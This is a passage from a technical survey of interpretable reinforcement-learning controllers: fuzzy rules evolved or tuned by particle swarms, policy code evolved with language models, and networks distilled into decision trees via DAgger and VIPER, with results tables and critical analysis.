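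MountainCar is also easy to solve with a short policy, since pushing the car in whichever direction it is rolling works. The experiment shows that evolution can find a very small fuzzy policy when one exists, but it provides little evidence about tasks with more inputs. Bishop and colleagues left a comparison with other learning methods to future work.

### Tuning a fixed number of rules

Daniel Hein and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich developed their method with gas and wind turbines in mind. Operators don't want a learning program to experiment on a running turbine, but they often have plenty of recorded data. In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2016) use such data to train neural networks that predict the machine's next state and reward. They then search for a fuzzy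 policy that does well in this learned simulation. After training, only the fuzzy rules control the machine.

Their rules use bell curves instead of triangles. The firing strength m of a rule is the product, over all inputs s, of

exp(−(c − s)² / 2σ²)

where c is the centre of the curve for that input and σ is its width. Each rule also has an output o, and the action is a weighted average of the outputs:

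action = tanh(α × Σ(m × o) / Σm)

The tanh function keeps the action between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply the action changes. Suppose a rule for full force left (−1) fires at 0.3 and a rule for full force right (+1) fires at 0.6. Their weighted average is 0.33, and with α = 3 the controller pushes right at 76 per cent of full force. A small change in the state changes the firing strengths, and therefore the push, only a little, so the control is smooth.

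The user chooses the number of rules, starting small and adding more until the score is good enough. A particle swarm then tunes all the numbers. This is a relative of evolutionary algorithms in which each candidate x moves through the space of possible settings with a velocity v:

v ← wv + c₁r₁(own best − x) + c₂r₂(neighbours' best − x)

x ← x + v

Here w, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate keeps some of its previous direction while moving towards the best settings that it and its neighbours have found.

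Hein and colleagues compared the result with neural fitted Q iteration, a 2005 neural network method, on the same recorded steps. Besides MountainCar, they used two tasks in which a moving cart must keep a hinged pole upright. In the second, the pole may start hanging down, so the cart must first swing it up. Scores nearer to zero are better, and they counted scores of about −43, −1.5 and −50 as success on the three tasks.

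| Task | Fuzzy rules | Fuzzy, 10,000 steps | Network, 10,000 steps | Fuzzy, 100,000 steps | Network, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | −42.22 | −43.47 | −41.99 | −43.12 |
| Pole balancing | 2 | −3.29 | −0.99 | −1.31 | −1.81 |
| Pole swing-up | 4 | −34.03 | −134.82 | −32.42 | −150.93 |

These are the scores of selected policies, and the average can be much worse. On swing-up with 100,000 steps, the fuzzy policies averaged −53 over ten runs, just short of the threshold for success. The network method never succeeded on that task, but Hein and colleagues say explicitly that they did not choose it as the strongest available method for comparison.

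The balancing results show a weakness of training policies in a learned simulation. When the simulation was learned from 10,000 steps or fewer, it wrongly predicted that a cart could recover after failing. The swarm found policies that exploited this error and did badly on the real task. Reading the rules would not necessarily reveal such a fault, since it lies in the simulation.

In another case, reading the rules did reveal a fault. One balancing policy scored well from every test state, but a plot of its two rules showed that if the cart was at rest near the right-hand end of the track with the pole upright, the first rule would fire and push the cart off the track. The test states had all been near the centre. People hope readable policies will expose faults like this, but the people who found this one had designed the system and knew the task very well.

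Even Hein and colleagues needed "some time for consideration" to understand the two-rule policy for MountainCar. Much of the first argument for fuzzy rules also doesn't apply to these policies. Each rule has its own centre and width for every input, so "left" need not mean the same thing in two rules. Hein and colleagues present the rules as plotted curves instead of sentences.

### Letting the search choose the inputs

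In the swarm method, every rule has a condition on every input, which is manageable with four inputs but not with dozens of sensors. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2018) therefore uses genetic programming to evolve the structure of the rules as well. Each policy is a tree of building blocks, such as rules, membership functions, inputs and numbers. Crossover swaps branches of the same type between two trees, so the children are always valid fuzzy policies. The search can add or drop rules and inputs, and it produces a Pareto front of return against complexity. A particle swarm then fine-tunes the numbers.

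The test used an industrial benchmark that imitates the difficulties of controlling a turbine. The controller adjusts three settings to reduce fuel use and wear, and the effects are noisy and delayed. It sees six measurements at each step and may use those from the last 30 steps, which makes 180 possible inputs.

For the swarm method, the researchers first had to select inputs with a separate procedure. The method scored −5,700 with a complexity of at least 129, where complexity is a weighted sum of the policy's building blocks. Genetic programming scored −5,635 with a complexity of 94. The score improved by only about 1 per cent, so the main gain is the shorter policy.

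On pole swing-up, where all four inputs matter, the larger search space was a drawback. The best genetic programming policy of complexity 63 or less had a penalty of 48.9 in the learned simulation, while the typical swarm-tuned policy of that size had 47.1. When Hein and colleagues moved the policies to the real dynamics, some of the evolved ones did better than the swarm-tuned ones. They suspect that swarm tuning had fitted the policies' numbers too closely to errors in the simulation.

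### Equations as a rival to fuzzy rules

The same group also tried dropping the rules altogether. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved short equations that compute the action directly from the inputs. The shortest policy for MountainCar is

action = velocity

which drives the car to the top from anywhere, though not in the fewest steps. On pole balancing and the industrial benchmark, a network scored better than the typical equation in the learned simulation. On the real dynamics the order changed, and equations with a complexity of 11 or more outperformed it. The network had a complexity of 2,471 on the first task and 43,617 on the second, and it seems to have fitted the simulation's errors.

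The researchers also evolved equations to copy the network's actions instead of maximising the return. These did almost as well on MountainCar, clearly worse on pole balancing and very badly on the industrial benchmark. A small error in copying each action can evidently cause a large loss of return.

*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compared eight methods on pole balancing, all using the same 10,000 recorded steps. Lower penalties are better. The first two controllers in the table are standard designs from control theory, and the other figures are averages over ten runs.

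| Controller | Penalty in the learned simulation | Penalty on the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID controller, tuned by hand | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| New plan computed at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Network, fitted Q iteration | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Network, tuned by particle swarm | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Fuzzy rules, tuned by particle swarm | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | 1.81 | 2.80 |
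| Equations, genetic programming | 1.88 | 2.71 |

On this task, making policies readable did not reduce performance. The planner, which had the most freedom to exploit the simulation, did best in simulation but much worse on the real dynamics. The table shows the best policies of any length, and the swarm-tuned ones had up to six rules, but a policy with only two fuzzy rules had a penalty of 2.72.

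A linear equation did just as well, with a penalty of 2.73:

push = 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular velocity + position + 0.94 × cart velocity

The equation has four numbers, while two fuzzy rules of this kind have 19. An engineer used to such formulas would surely find the equation easier to check. A linear formula suits balancing because the pole stays nearly upright. Fuzzy rules might suit swing-up better, since the right push changes when the pole hangs down, but the group's two studies of equations don't include swing-up.

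Hein and colleagues also evolved an equation for a physical cart with cheap, noisy sensors, using about 17,000 steps recorded while a person drove the cart with a game pad. The first equation they tried balanced the pole. One of its terms divides by 0.65 plus an earlier angular velocity. A reader can therefore see that the output could become extreme if that velocity came close to −0.65, which a few successful test runs might never show.

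### Keeping the words meaningful

A membership function can have almost any shape and position, and a search that looks only at the return has no reason to prefer one that matches an everyday word. De Oliveira (1999), in *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization*, warned that fuzzy systems optimised by evolution or neural learning generally lose their interpretation in words. Researchers have responded with constraints on the search. Alonso and colleagues list many of them, including these:

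- *Distinct sets.* Different words should refer to clearly different ranges, although some overlap is fine.
- *Coverage.* Every value of an input should fit at least one word reasonably well, usually to degree 0.5 or more.
- *Order.* "Low" should come before "medium", and "medium" before "high".
- *Few words.* Nine words per input is about the most that people can remember, and three to five is more convenient.
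- *Completeness.* In every possible state, at least one rule should fire with a strength above a threshold, usually 0.5.
- *Locality.* In each region, one rule should be mainly responsible for the action.

Keeping fuzzy sets distinct conflicts with covering the whole input range, so designers often let the sets for neighbouring words cross at a membership of 0.5. Fuzzy MoCoCo guarantees this crossing. It also divides each input range into equal bands, one for each word, and places each word's peak in the middle 75 per cent of its band, so the words can never swap places or merge. But the three-rule policy is incomplete, because no rule fires in some states.

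The swarm-tuned policies fail in other ways. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every state gets an action. But in a state far from both rules, one might fire at 0.001 and the other at 0.0001. The first would then get about 91 per cent of the weight in the average, although neither rule describes the state. The four-rule swing-up policy also breaks the locality constraint. It has rules for catching a falling pole and for swinging a hanging one, but none for keeping the pole upright at the centre. Hein and colleagues explain that balancing comes from the interaction of the other rules, so a reader can't find this behaviour in any one of them.

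Mencar and Fanelli (2008), in *Interpretability constraints for fuzzy information granulation*, found that researchers disagree about which constraints to adopt because they mean different things by interpretability.

Tuning can also change the meaning of a word after an expert has approved it. Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2010), in *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability*, measure this change in three ways: how far the peak of each triangle has moved, how much the balance between its two sides has changed, and how similar its area is to the original. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, and a value near 1 indicates the words have kept their meaning.

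Suppose tuning moves the peak of "left" from −0.6 to −0.5 and leaves the ends at −1.0 and −0.2. The method allows the peak to move by at most 0.2, half its original distance to either end. The peak has moved 0.1, half of that limit, so the first score is 0.5. The two sides were both 0.4 wide and are now 0.5 and 0.3 wide, so the second score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The rule still reads "left", but a car at −0.8 now fits the word less well.

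Gacto and colleagues made the index one of the goals of an evolutionary search and tested it on nine datasets. Tuning could still help when the words stayed close to their original meanings. In an example run on one dataset, the solution that changed those meanings least had about 37 per cent lower test error than the untuned rules. Across all nine, the most accurate solutions were generally more accurate than those from a search without the index, perhaps because a second goal kept the candidates more varied. These were regression problems, however, and a controller might need larger changes because each action affects the states that follow.

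### Gradient training and recent controllers

Unlike sharp rules, fuzzy rules have a slope that gradient methods can follow, so researchers can train them much as they train neural networks, and several recent projects do. Evolution is still useful for choosing the number of rules and which inputs to use, because these choices have no slope.

Shankar, Louw and Cohen (2025), in *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a fuzzy controller with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. All four training runs reached the maximum return of 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. But the four inputs first pass through a network with layers of 128 and 127 units, and the fuzzy sets apply to that network's outputs. An operator can't interpret a condition on one of 127 unnamed features. Shankar and colleagues plan to identify the rules that matter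 with explanation tools designed for opaque models, which suggests that the rules don't explain much by themselves.

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes a fuzzy controller for an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines. It has nine rules for each direction of control, with conditions on two quantities an engineer would recognise, the error and its rate of change. However, the researchers trained the rules to copy an existing PID controller, so the results show how closely nine rules can imitate that controller, but not whether fuzzy rules can find a better strategy.

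In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), each fuzzy rule has a weight, and the controller picks actions at random, with a higher probability for those that have more support from the rules. The weights reintroduce a difficulty found in XCS, because a reader needs them as well as the rules to predict what the agent will probably do.

*A Genetic Fuzzy-Enabled Framework on Robotic Manipulation for In-Space Servicing* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve fuzzy rules for controlling a robot arm for repairing satellites. The rules adjust the settings of a linear quadratic regulator, which moves the arm. The average control cost was about 18.5 per cent lower than with the standard regulator, and the combined controller did better in 86 of the 88 training cases. An inspector can read the rules to see when the settings change, but needs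 the regulator's formula to work out how the arm will move.

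## The case for evolving program code with language models

The evolutionary searches described so far mostly change policies at random, and only the score shows whether a change helped. In a newer method, a language model proposes the changes. Each policy is a short program, usually in Python, and the first population comes either from the model or from a starting policy that researchers supply. Much as before, a simulator runs each program for several episodes, and the best programs stay in the population. The model then writes new programs using the parents' code, their scores and an instruction such as "adjust the thresholds" or "combine the strengths of these two".

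The finished policy runs without the language model. In *AutoHarness* (2026), complete Python policies for 16 one-player text games cost almost nothing to run, while test runs in which GPT-5.2 played the games directly cost about $640.

A random edit to the FrozenLake rules can only change numbers in a fixed format. A language model can also add a variable with a meaningful name, a comment explaining a threshold, or a standard piece of control logic, such as braking harder the faster something falls. Sensible proposals also reduce the number of candidates the search must test. Bishop and colleagues' simpler system evaluated 28,000 rule sets in one FrozenLake run, while searches with language models often use a few hundred to a few thousand model requests.

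A language model's reliance on familiar ideas can narrow the search. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers for hot steel rolling and repeatedly produced the industry's conventional strategies. When the prompt required something radically different, three of four attempts in one run failed badly.

### Three prompting strategies on LunarLander

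In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method on LunarLander, a standard task in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The policy receives eight numbers that give the lander's position, velocity, angle and rate of turn, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step it fires the main, left or right engine, or none. A good landing earns reward, while crashes and fuel use reduce it.

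The language model was GPT-4o. Each population had 10 policies, and a policy's fitness was its average reward over 10 episodes. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting the model:

- *FunSearch* shows it policies in order from worse to better and asks it to continue the trend.
- *Evolution of Heuristics*, or EoH, uses five separate instructions, including ones for combining parents, changing the structure and tuning the numbers.
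- *EvoEngineer* adds statistics from the episodes, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and asks for a rationale with the code.

They also trained a network for a million steps with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. An extended EvoEngineer run used about the same number of steps.

| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Success rate | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
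| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% | 20–35 |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% | 25–40 |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% | 30–50 |
| EvoEngineer, extended | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% | 59 |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% | – |

EvoEngineer did best of the three, but it was also given the most help, and some of its advantage may come from the hints, which contain human knowledge about landing. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 56 around EvoEngineer's average of 66.6.

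### What the 70 per cent means

Guo and colleagues emphasise that the evolved code succeeded more often than the network (70 per cent against 60 per cent). They describe 10 evaluation episodes per policy and no separate test set, so these figures appear to represent seven successes against six. Two equally good policies would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons. The extended result also has no error bar and seems to come from a single run. If the search selected the policy on the same episodes that produced the 70 per cent, its success rate in new episodes is probably lower.

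Judging by the average rewards, however, the network may have landed safely more often than the code did. An episode counts as a success if it scores at least 200. If the successful episodes averaged 250 for both policies, the code's failures must have averaged about −105, which suggests crashes, while the network's must have averaged about 160, which could be safe landings that wasted fuel.

The evidence for readability is also thin. Guo and colleagues planned to measure it by line count and a standard count of branches, but they report only line counts. Nobody outside the project read the policies. They write that longer evolution shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs.

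Line count is a poor measure of how maintainable a policy is, as Weng (2026) argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients*. A 500-line policy with clear modules and good tests may be much easier to change safely than an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other.

### Inspecting the lander's code

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of the 59-line policy. It works like the ordered rule lists in the earlier sections, since the first rule that applies decides the action. In words, with height and speed in the simulator's units, the rules are:

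1. Above 0.6, if falling faster than 1.0, fire the main engine.
2. Above 0.6, if tilted or turning, fire a side engine to correct it.
3. Between 0.2 and 0.6, if falling faster than 0.5, fire the main engine.
4. Between 0.2 and 0.6, if off to one side and drifting further away, fire a side engine.
5. Between 0.2 and 0.6, if tilted, fire a side engine.
6. If falling faster than 0.2, fire the main engine.
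7. If more than 0.1 to either side of the pad's centre, fire a side engine.
8. Otherwise, do nothing.

At high altitude, braking comes before tilt correction. The main engine pushes along the lander's axis, so if the lander is falling fast and tilted by 30 degrees, the sideways push is half the thrust. Rule 2 can't correct the tilt until the fall has slowed to 1.0. An overseer might want to swap the first two rules, but levelling the lander first would delay braking, so someone would have to test the change.

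A second problem, easier to miss, is that rules 6 to 8 aren't restricted to low altitude, although the comment above them reads "Phase 3: Low altitude". They have no "else" or height condition, so Python reaches them whenever no earlier rule has chosen an action. If the lander is high up, level and falling at 0.5, for example, rules 1 and 2 don't apply, so rule 6 fires the main engine.

According to the comments, the lander may fall at up to 1.0 at high altitude before it brakes. In the code as printed, however, a level lander brakes when its falling speed reaches 0.2 at any height, and the higher limits only decide when braking takes priority over the other corrections. Such a slow descent would burn extra fuel. The full policy has further rules for the rate of turn and leg contact, and may also have a condition that the excerpt omits.

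This inspection requires no simulator, and it suggests testing the lander from a start high up, tilted and falling fast. Someone reading a list of 10,000 network weights would not think of that test. But the code alone can't show how often the lander gets into this state, or whether it explains any of the failures.

### Showing the model what went wrong

A score shows the language model how badly a policy did but not why. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, therefore also give the model pictures of the policy in action, such as a lander's path overlaid in one image. Their system, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 policies. It has two instructions for creating new strategies based on parent policies, and two for using the pictures to correct the logic or adjust important numbers.

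Hu and colleagues tested MLES on Lunar Lander and on Car Racing, in which the policy receives only images of the track and controls steering, throttle and brake. They used GPT-4o-mini with 2,000 requests per run and averaged the results over five runs. In the table, a Lunar Lander score above 1 means the craft landed safely from every start, and a Car Racing score of 100 means the car completed every track.

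| Policy | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH, without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Hu and colleagues report separate test scores, which matter because training used only five starts for the lander and four tracks for the car. MLES's lander score fell from 1.090 in training to 0.819 on ten test starts, slightly below the network's. On the ten test tracks, MLES scored slightly higher than the network. PPO had the same number of episodes as MLES, 10,000 for the lander and 8,000 for the car, so the comparison doesn't show what a network could achieve with much longer training.

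The starting policy also helped. Without one, GPT-4o-mini reached a training score of only 0.667 on Lunar Lander, while the newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.013.

The Car Racing result is more interesting for inspection, because none of the readable policies in earlier sections worked from raw images. The evolved program first extracts features of the track with standard image-processing functions and then decides how to drive. A reader can check the two parts separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a neural network could extract the features in harder tasks, which would leave only the decisions readable.

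### Results with stronger models

GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models do much better. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. On a version of LunarLander with adjustable engine power, its programs averaged about 290 over three runs, with each program tested on 100 episodes. Networks trained with PPO for 10 million steps averaged 228. The agent could read the simulator's source code, but it did equally well without it. The low average reward that Guo and colleagues found therefore probably reflects a weaker model and a small budget rather than a limit on what readable code can do in this task.

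In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), programs also matched or beat the best network on 10 of 13 fluid-control problems. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of a program and a numerical method tunes it. The resulting programs beat PPO on all six Atari games tested, although PPO was trained for only 100,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues had a single agent write a policy and revise it when it failed, without a population, so their results support readable code more than they support evolution. The best evidence for evolution comes from *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 on two simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm moves a tower of four cubes between containers without putting a larger cube on a smaller one, which takes at least 15 moves. In the other, a household robot heats an apple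 in a microwave and puts bread in a fridge.

After five generations of 24 new programs each, the evolved policies succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes on the first task and 100 per cent on the second. Without evolution, the best of 24 programs never succeeded, but that comparison had only a fifth of the candidates. A fairer test, with the full number of candidates but no crossover, also produced no successes. The household policies succeeded in 78 per cent of kitchens not used in the search. When Sygkounas and colleagues evolved policies in one kitchen instead of three, the success rate across 29 kitchens was only 9 per cent. With some recalibration, the best tower policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on a physical robot.

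Programs still do worse than neural networks at precise control. On nine datasets of recorded movements by simulated walking and running robots, programs from Zhang and colleagues scored 59.9 on average, against 80.6 for the best network method. Some of these programs were hardly rules. One controller for a hopping robot compares the current state with 48,000 stored examples and calculates an action from the nearest ones. A person can read its procedure but would find its behaviour about as hard to predict as a network's.

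Code can also become harder to read as an agent improves it. Weng used Codex with GPT-5.4 to write a policy for the Atari game Breakout, and the policy's score rose from 387 to the maximum of 864. Several gains came from special cases. For example, once the score reaches 432, if the ball is low, the policy adjusts its estimate of the paddle's position by two pixels, in a direction that depends on the last move. Weng warns that unless the agent regularly simplifies the code, such patches accumulate until even the agent can't maintain the program.

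### When names and comments mislead

The main objection to this method is that fluent names and comments can misdescribe what the code does. Comments have no effect on a program's score, so selection does nothing to keep them accurate. Later edits can make a comment wrong, and the language model may rely on it when it next revises the program. A list of evolved numbers is harder to read but less likely to give false confidence. The graduate students who reviewed the MLES policies for Hu and colleagues found the comments particularly helpful, which makes errors in them more serious.

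The steel-rolling controllers, for example, choose how much to reduce a heated slab's thickness on each of up to 25 passes between rollers. In the best program, a branch labelled "CONSERVATIVE" is meant to split the final reduction into two gentler passes, but Siboni and colleagues point out that it never runs. An earlier rule makes the whole remaining reduction in one pass whenever the equipment allows it, and those are the only cases the branch was meant to handle. A reader who skimmed the comments would wrongly think that the controller finishes gently.

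Supporters reply that people don't have to trust the comments because they can run and test the code. A tool that counts how often each line runs would flag the unused branch. People can also test a network in a simulator, but code makes it easier to choose useful tests and find the line responsible for a failure.

Siboni and colleagues used Z3, a program that proves logical statements, to check 174 evolved controllers. They proved that none of them ever rolls the steel thinner than the target, exceeds the limit on a single reduction or requests a negative reduction. The whole audit, including tests on 207 inputs, took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

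The best controller passed these safety checks but got stuck on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. In one of them, the slab had 3.400015 mm left to remove, just over the finishing rule's 3.4 mm limit, so that rule didn't apply. The next rule requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored because the minimum was 1 mm. Because the slab hadn't changed, the controller repeated the request until the episode ended. A simple check for continued progress would have exposed the fault, but none was included.

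The audit tool had faults too. An early version produced invalid proofs for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. But in one setting the best controller requests 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The tool couldn't translate part of the code and used an outdated value instead. Siboni and colleagues discovered this when they ran the audit on all 174 programs, and concluded that such tools need tests as well.

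## The case for training a network and distilling it into rules

Researchers who favour distillation first train a neural network, the teacher, and then fit a simpler model, the student, to its choices. They argue that finding good behaviour and writing it down briefly are separate problems, and that gradient training is much better at the first. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) draws on earlier work suggesting that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same behaviour.

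Their own results on cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, fit this view. An older method that trains decision trees without a teacher reached a return of 104 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. A tree distilled from a network scored the full 200 with a single yes-or-no test.

Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, made a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of fuzzy controller both directly and by distillation. When the controller replaced the network in deep Q-learning, a standard training method, it never learned a satisfactory policy on CartPole, MountainCar or LunarLander, even with two or three times as many rules or more than three times as much training. When it was trained to copy a network instead, it nearly matched that network on the first two tasks with only two rules, after about ten episodes of copying on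 CartPole and five on MountainCar.

This failure may be due more to Q-learning than to rules. Bishop and colleagues and Hein and colleagues each found small fuzzy policies for MountainCar without a teacher. Shankar and colleagues also trained a fuzzy controller directly on CartPole, although theirs had a large network in front of the rules.

A student meant to replace the network should be tested for high return, even if it often disagrees with its teacher, while one meant only to describe the network should be tested for high fidelity, especially in the states where the network goes wrong. Return and fidelity can differ, since students sometimes earn higher returns than their teachers. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) suggests one reason students can do better. The teacher in that study was only partly trained and still chose at random among actions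 with similar probabilities, while the students always took the same action in the same state.

### Why copying recorded actions fails

The simplest way to distil a policy is to let the teacher run the task, record every state with the action it took, and fit a student to the record. But the student's own actions determine which states it meets next, and these may not be in the record. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem with tasks that included a kart-racing game. If the teacher always keeps to the middle of the track, the record contains no examples of steering back from the edge. A student that turns slightly too late ends up in a state it has never seen, where its next action is little better than a guess and may take it further off course.

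Suppose the student errs with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, and an episode lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later states, the student would make about Tε errors per episode. But the first error can come at any step, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too, so the expected number can grow in proportion to T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 200 steps, Tε is 0.2 and T²ε is 40. A student that matches the teacher 99.9 per cent of the time in the teacher's own states can therefore still earn a poor return. Compounding errors may also explain why the equations that Hein and colleagues evolved to copy a network did so badly on the industrial benchmark.

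### How DAgger repairs the drift

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the student make its mistakes during training and adds the teacher's corrections to the data:

1. The teacher runs the task, and DAgger records each state with the teacher's action.
2. DAgger fits a student to these examples.
3. The student runs the task, and DAgger records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
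4. For each of these states, DAgger looks up the action that the teacher would have taken and adds the pair to the data.
5. DAgger fits a new student to all the data collected so far and returns to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the student that does best in validation. Step 4 can take a lot of work with a human teacher, but a network can label any number of states with almost no work, so DAgger is well suited to distillation.

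Ross and colleagues proved a bound on the student's total cost J:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

Here ε is the error of the best available student on the states from all rounds, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the episode. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the teacher takes over immediately. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the total loss in performance grows only in proportion to T. But when one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, as when a pole falls over, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain copying.

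### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced, gives more weight to states where a mistake could be expensive. It needs two quantities from the teacher. Q(s, a) is the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and the teacher's policy chooses every later action. V(s) is the return if the teacher chooses this action too. The weight of a state is

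w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In FrozenLake without slipping, with γ at 0.95, the player at row 2, column 2 is two moves from the goal, so V is 0.95. Moving right leads into a hole and returns 0, so the weight is 0.95. At the start tile, V is 0.774. The worst move there is into the edge of the map, which wastes a step and lowers the return to 0.735, so the weight is only 0.039.

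VIPER adds one step to the DAgger loop. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the collected examples, with probabilities proportional to their weights. An example from row 2, column 2 is about 25 times as likely to be drawn as one from the start tile. VIPER then grows a tree with CART, a standard algorithm that picks the question that best separates the actions and repeats this within each branch. After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree.

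The weighting made the trees much smaller on the Atari game Pong. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459.

However, the weight depends only on the worst action, so VIPER treats all wrong actions in a state alike. At row 2, column 2, moving left delays the player by two steps and lowers the return by about 0.09, while moving right lowers it by 0.95. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, therefore score each action by its own advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and grow the tree to maximise the total. Their method can also learn from the teacher's recorded episodes alone. They worry that DAgger's extra data include states the teacher would never visit, which still affect the shape of the tree. The advantage score alone works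 only for large trees, so for small trees they add a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher.

Another difficulty is that many teachers don't provide Q. PPO, for example, learns a probability for each action and an estimate of V. Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the action's probability, while *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's scores for its two preferred actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network prefers an action, but a network could be almost certain about a choice that hardly affects the reward.

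### A student that copies more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why counting agreements can mislead. An agent starts at position 0, in the middle of a corridor, and can move left or right. In a version with positions from −9 to 9 and a limit of 30 steps, the reward is 29.5 for reaching the right-hand end and zero for reaching the left-hand end. At position −8, just before the left-hand end, the agent can also move down for a reward of 30. Trying to move down anywhere else ends the episode with no reward.

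The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down. Suppose there are only two possible students, one that always goes left and one that always goes right:

| Student | Positions visited | Agrees with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The first student makes one mistake, when it walks past the prize. The second disagrees with the teacher at every position except the last, because the teacher would turn back and head for the larger prize. A method that maximises fidelity would choose the first student, which wins no prize.

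Bastani and colleagues instead measure the loss V(s) − Q(s, a) for the action the student takes. Summed over an episode, this loss equals the teacher's return minus the student's. The difference is 30 for the first student and 0.5 for the second, so the loss ranks them correctly.

VIPER's weighting can still favour the wrong student. It uses the lowest Q over all actions, and going down is fatal nearly everywhere in the corridor, so every position from −8 to 8 has a weight of 30. The always-left student makes one error, for a weighted total of 30, while the always-right student makes nine, for a total of 270. If the lowest Q were taken only over the moves that each position allows, the weight would be 30 at −8, 0.5 at 8 and 0 in between, and the always-right student would have the lower total. The example is a good argument against fidelity as a goal, but VIPER's weighting only approximates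 the loss that would pick the right student.

### What the performance bound covers

With J as the negative of the return, Bastani and colleagues prove that one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

The student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most T times ε, plus a term that grows very slowly, where ε is the average weighted error of the best possible student on the states from all rounds. DAgger's factor u does not appear in this bound because the weights already account for how much return a mistake loses. A student that is accurate in the critical states therefore has a good bound even if it often errs elsewhere.

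The result holds with high probability after enough rounds, and the number required grows with the square of T and the square of the largest weight. Ignoring constants, that comes to over a billion rounds for a 200-step task in which one mistake can lose everything, while the Pong experiment used 80.

The bound also doesn't strictly apply to the trees that VIPER grows. The proof requires a training method whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single student. Such methods exist when the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. The error of a decision tree is not convex in its questions and thresholds. CART is also greedy, meaning that it chooses the question that looks best at each step and never revises it, so it can miss a much better tree whose first question seems unhelpful. Even when a small ε shows that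 a good tree exists, CART may not find it. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that using CART is a heuristic, so the case for VIPER depends on its experimental results.

### VIPER's trees and a fault in toy Pong

These are the main results from 2018.

| Task | Nodes | Rules (leaves) | Return | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |

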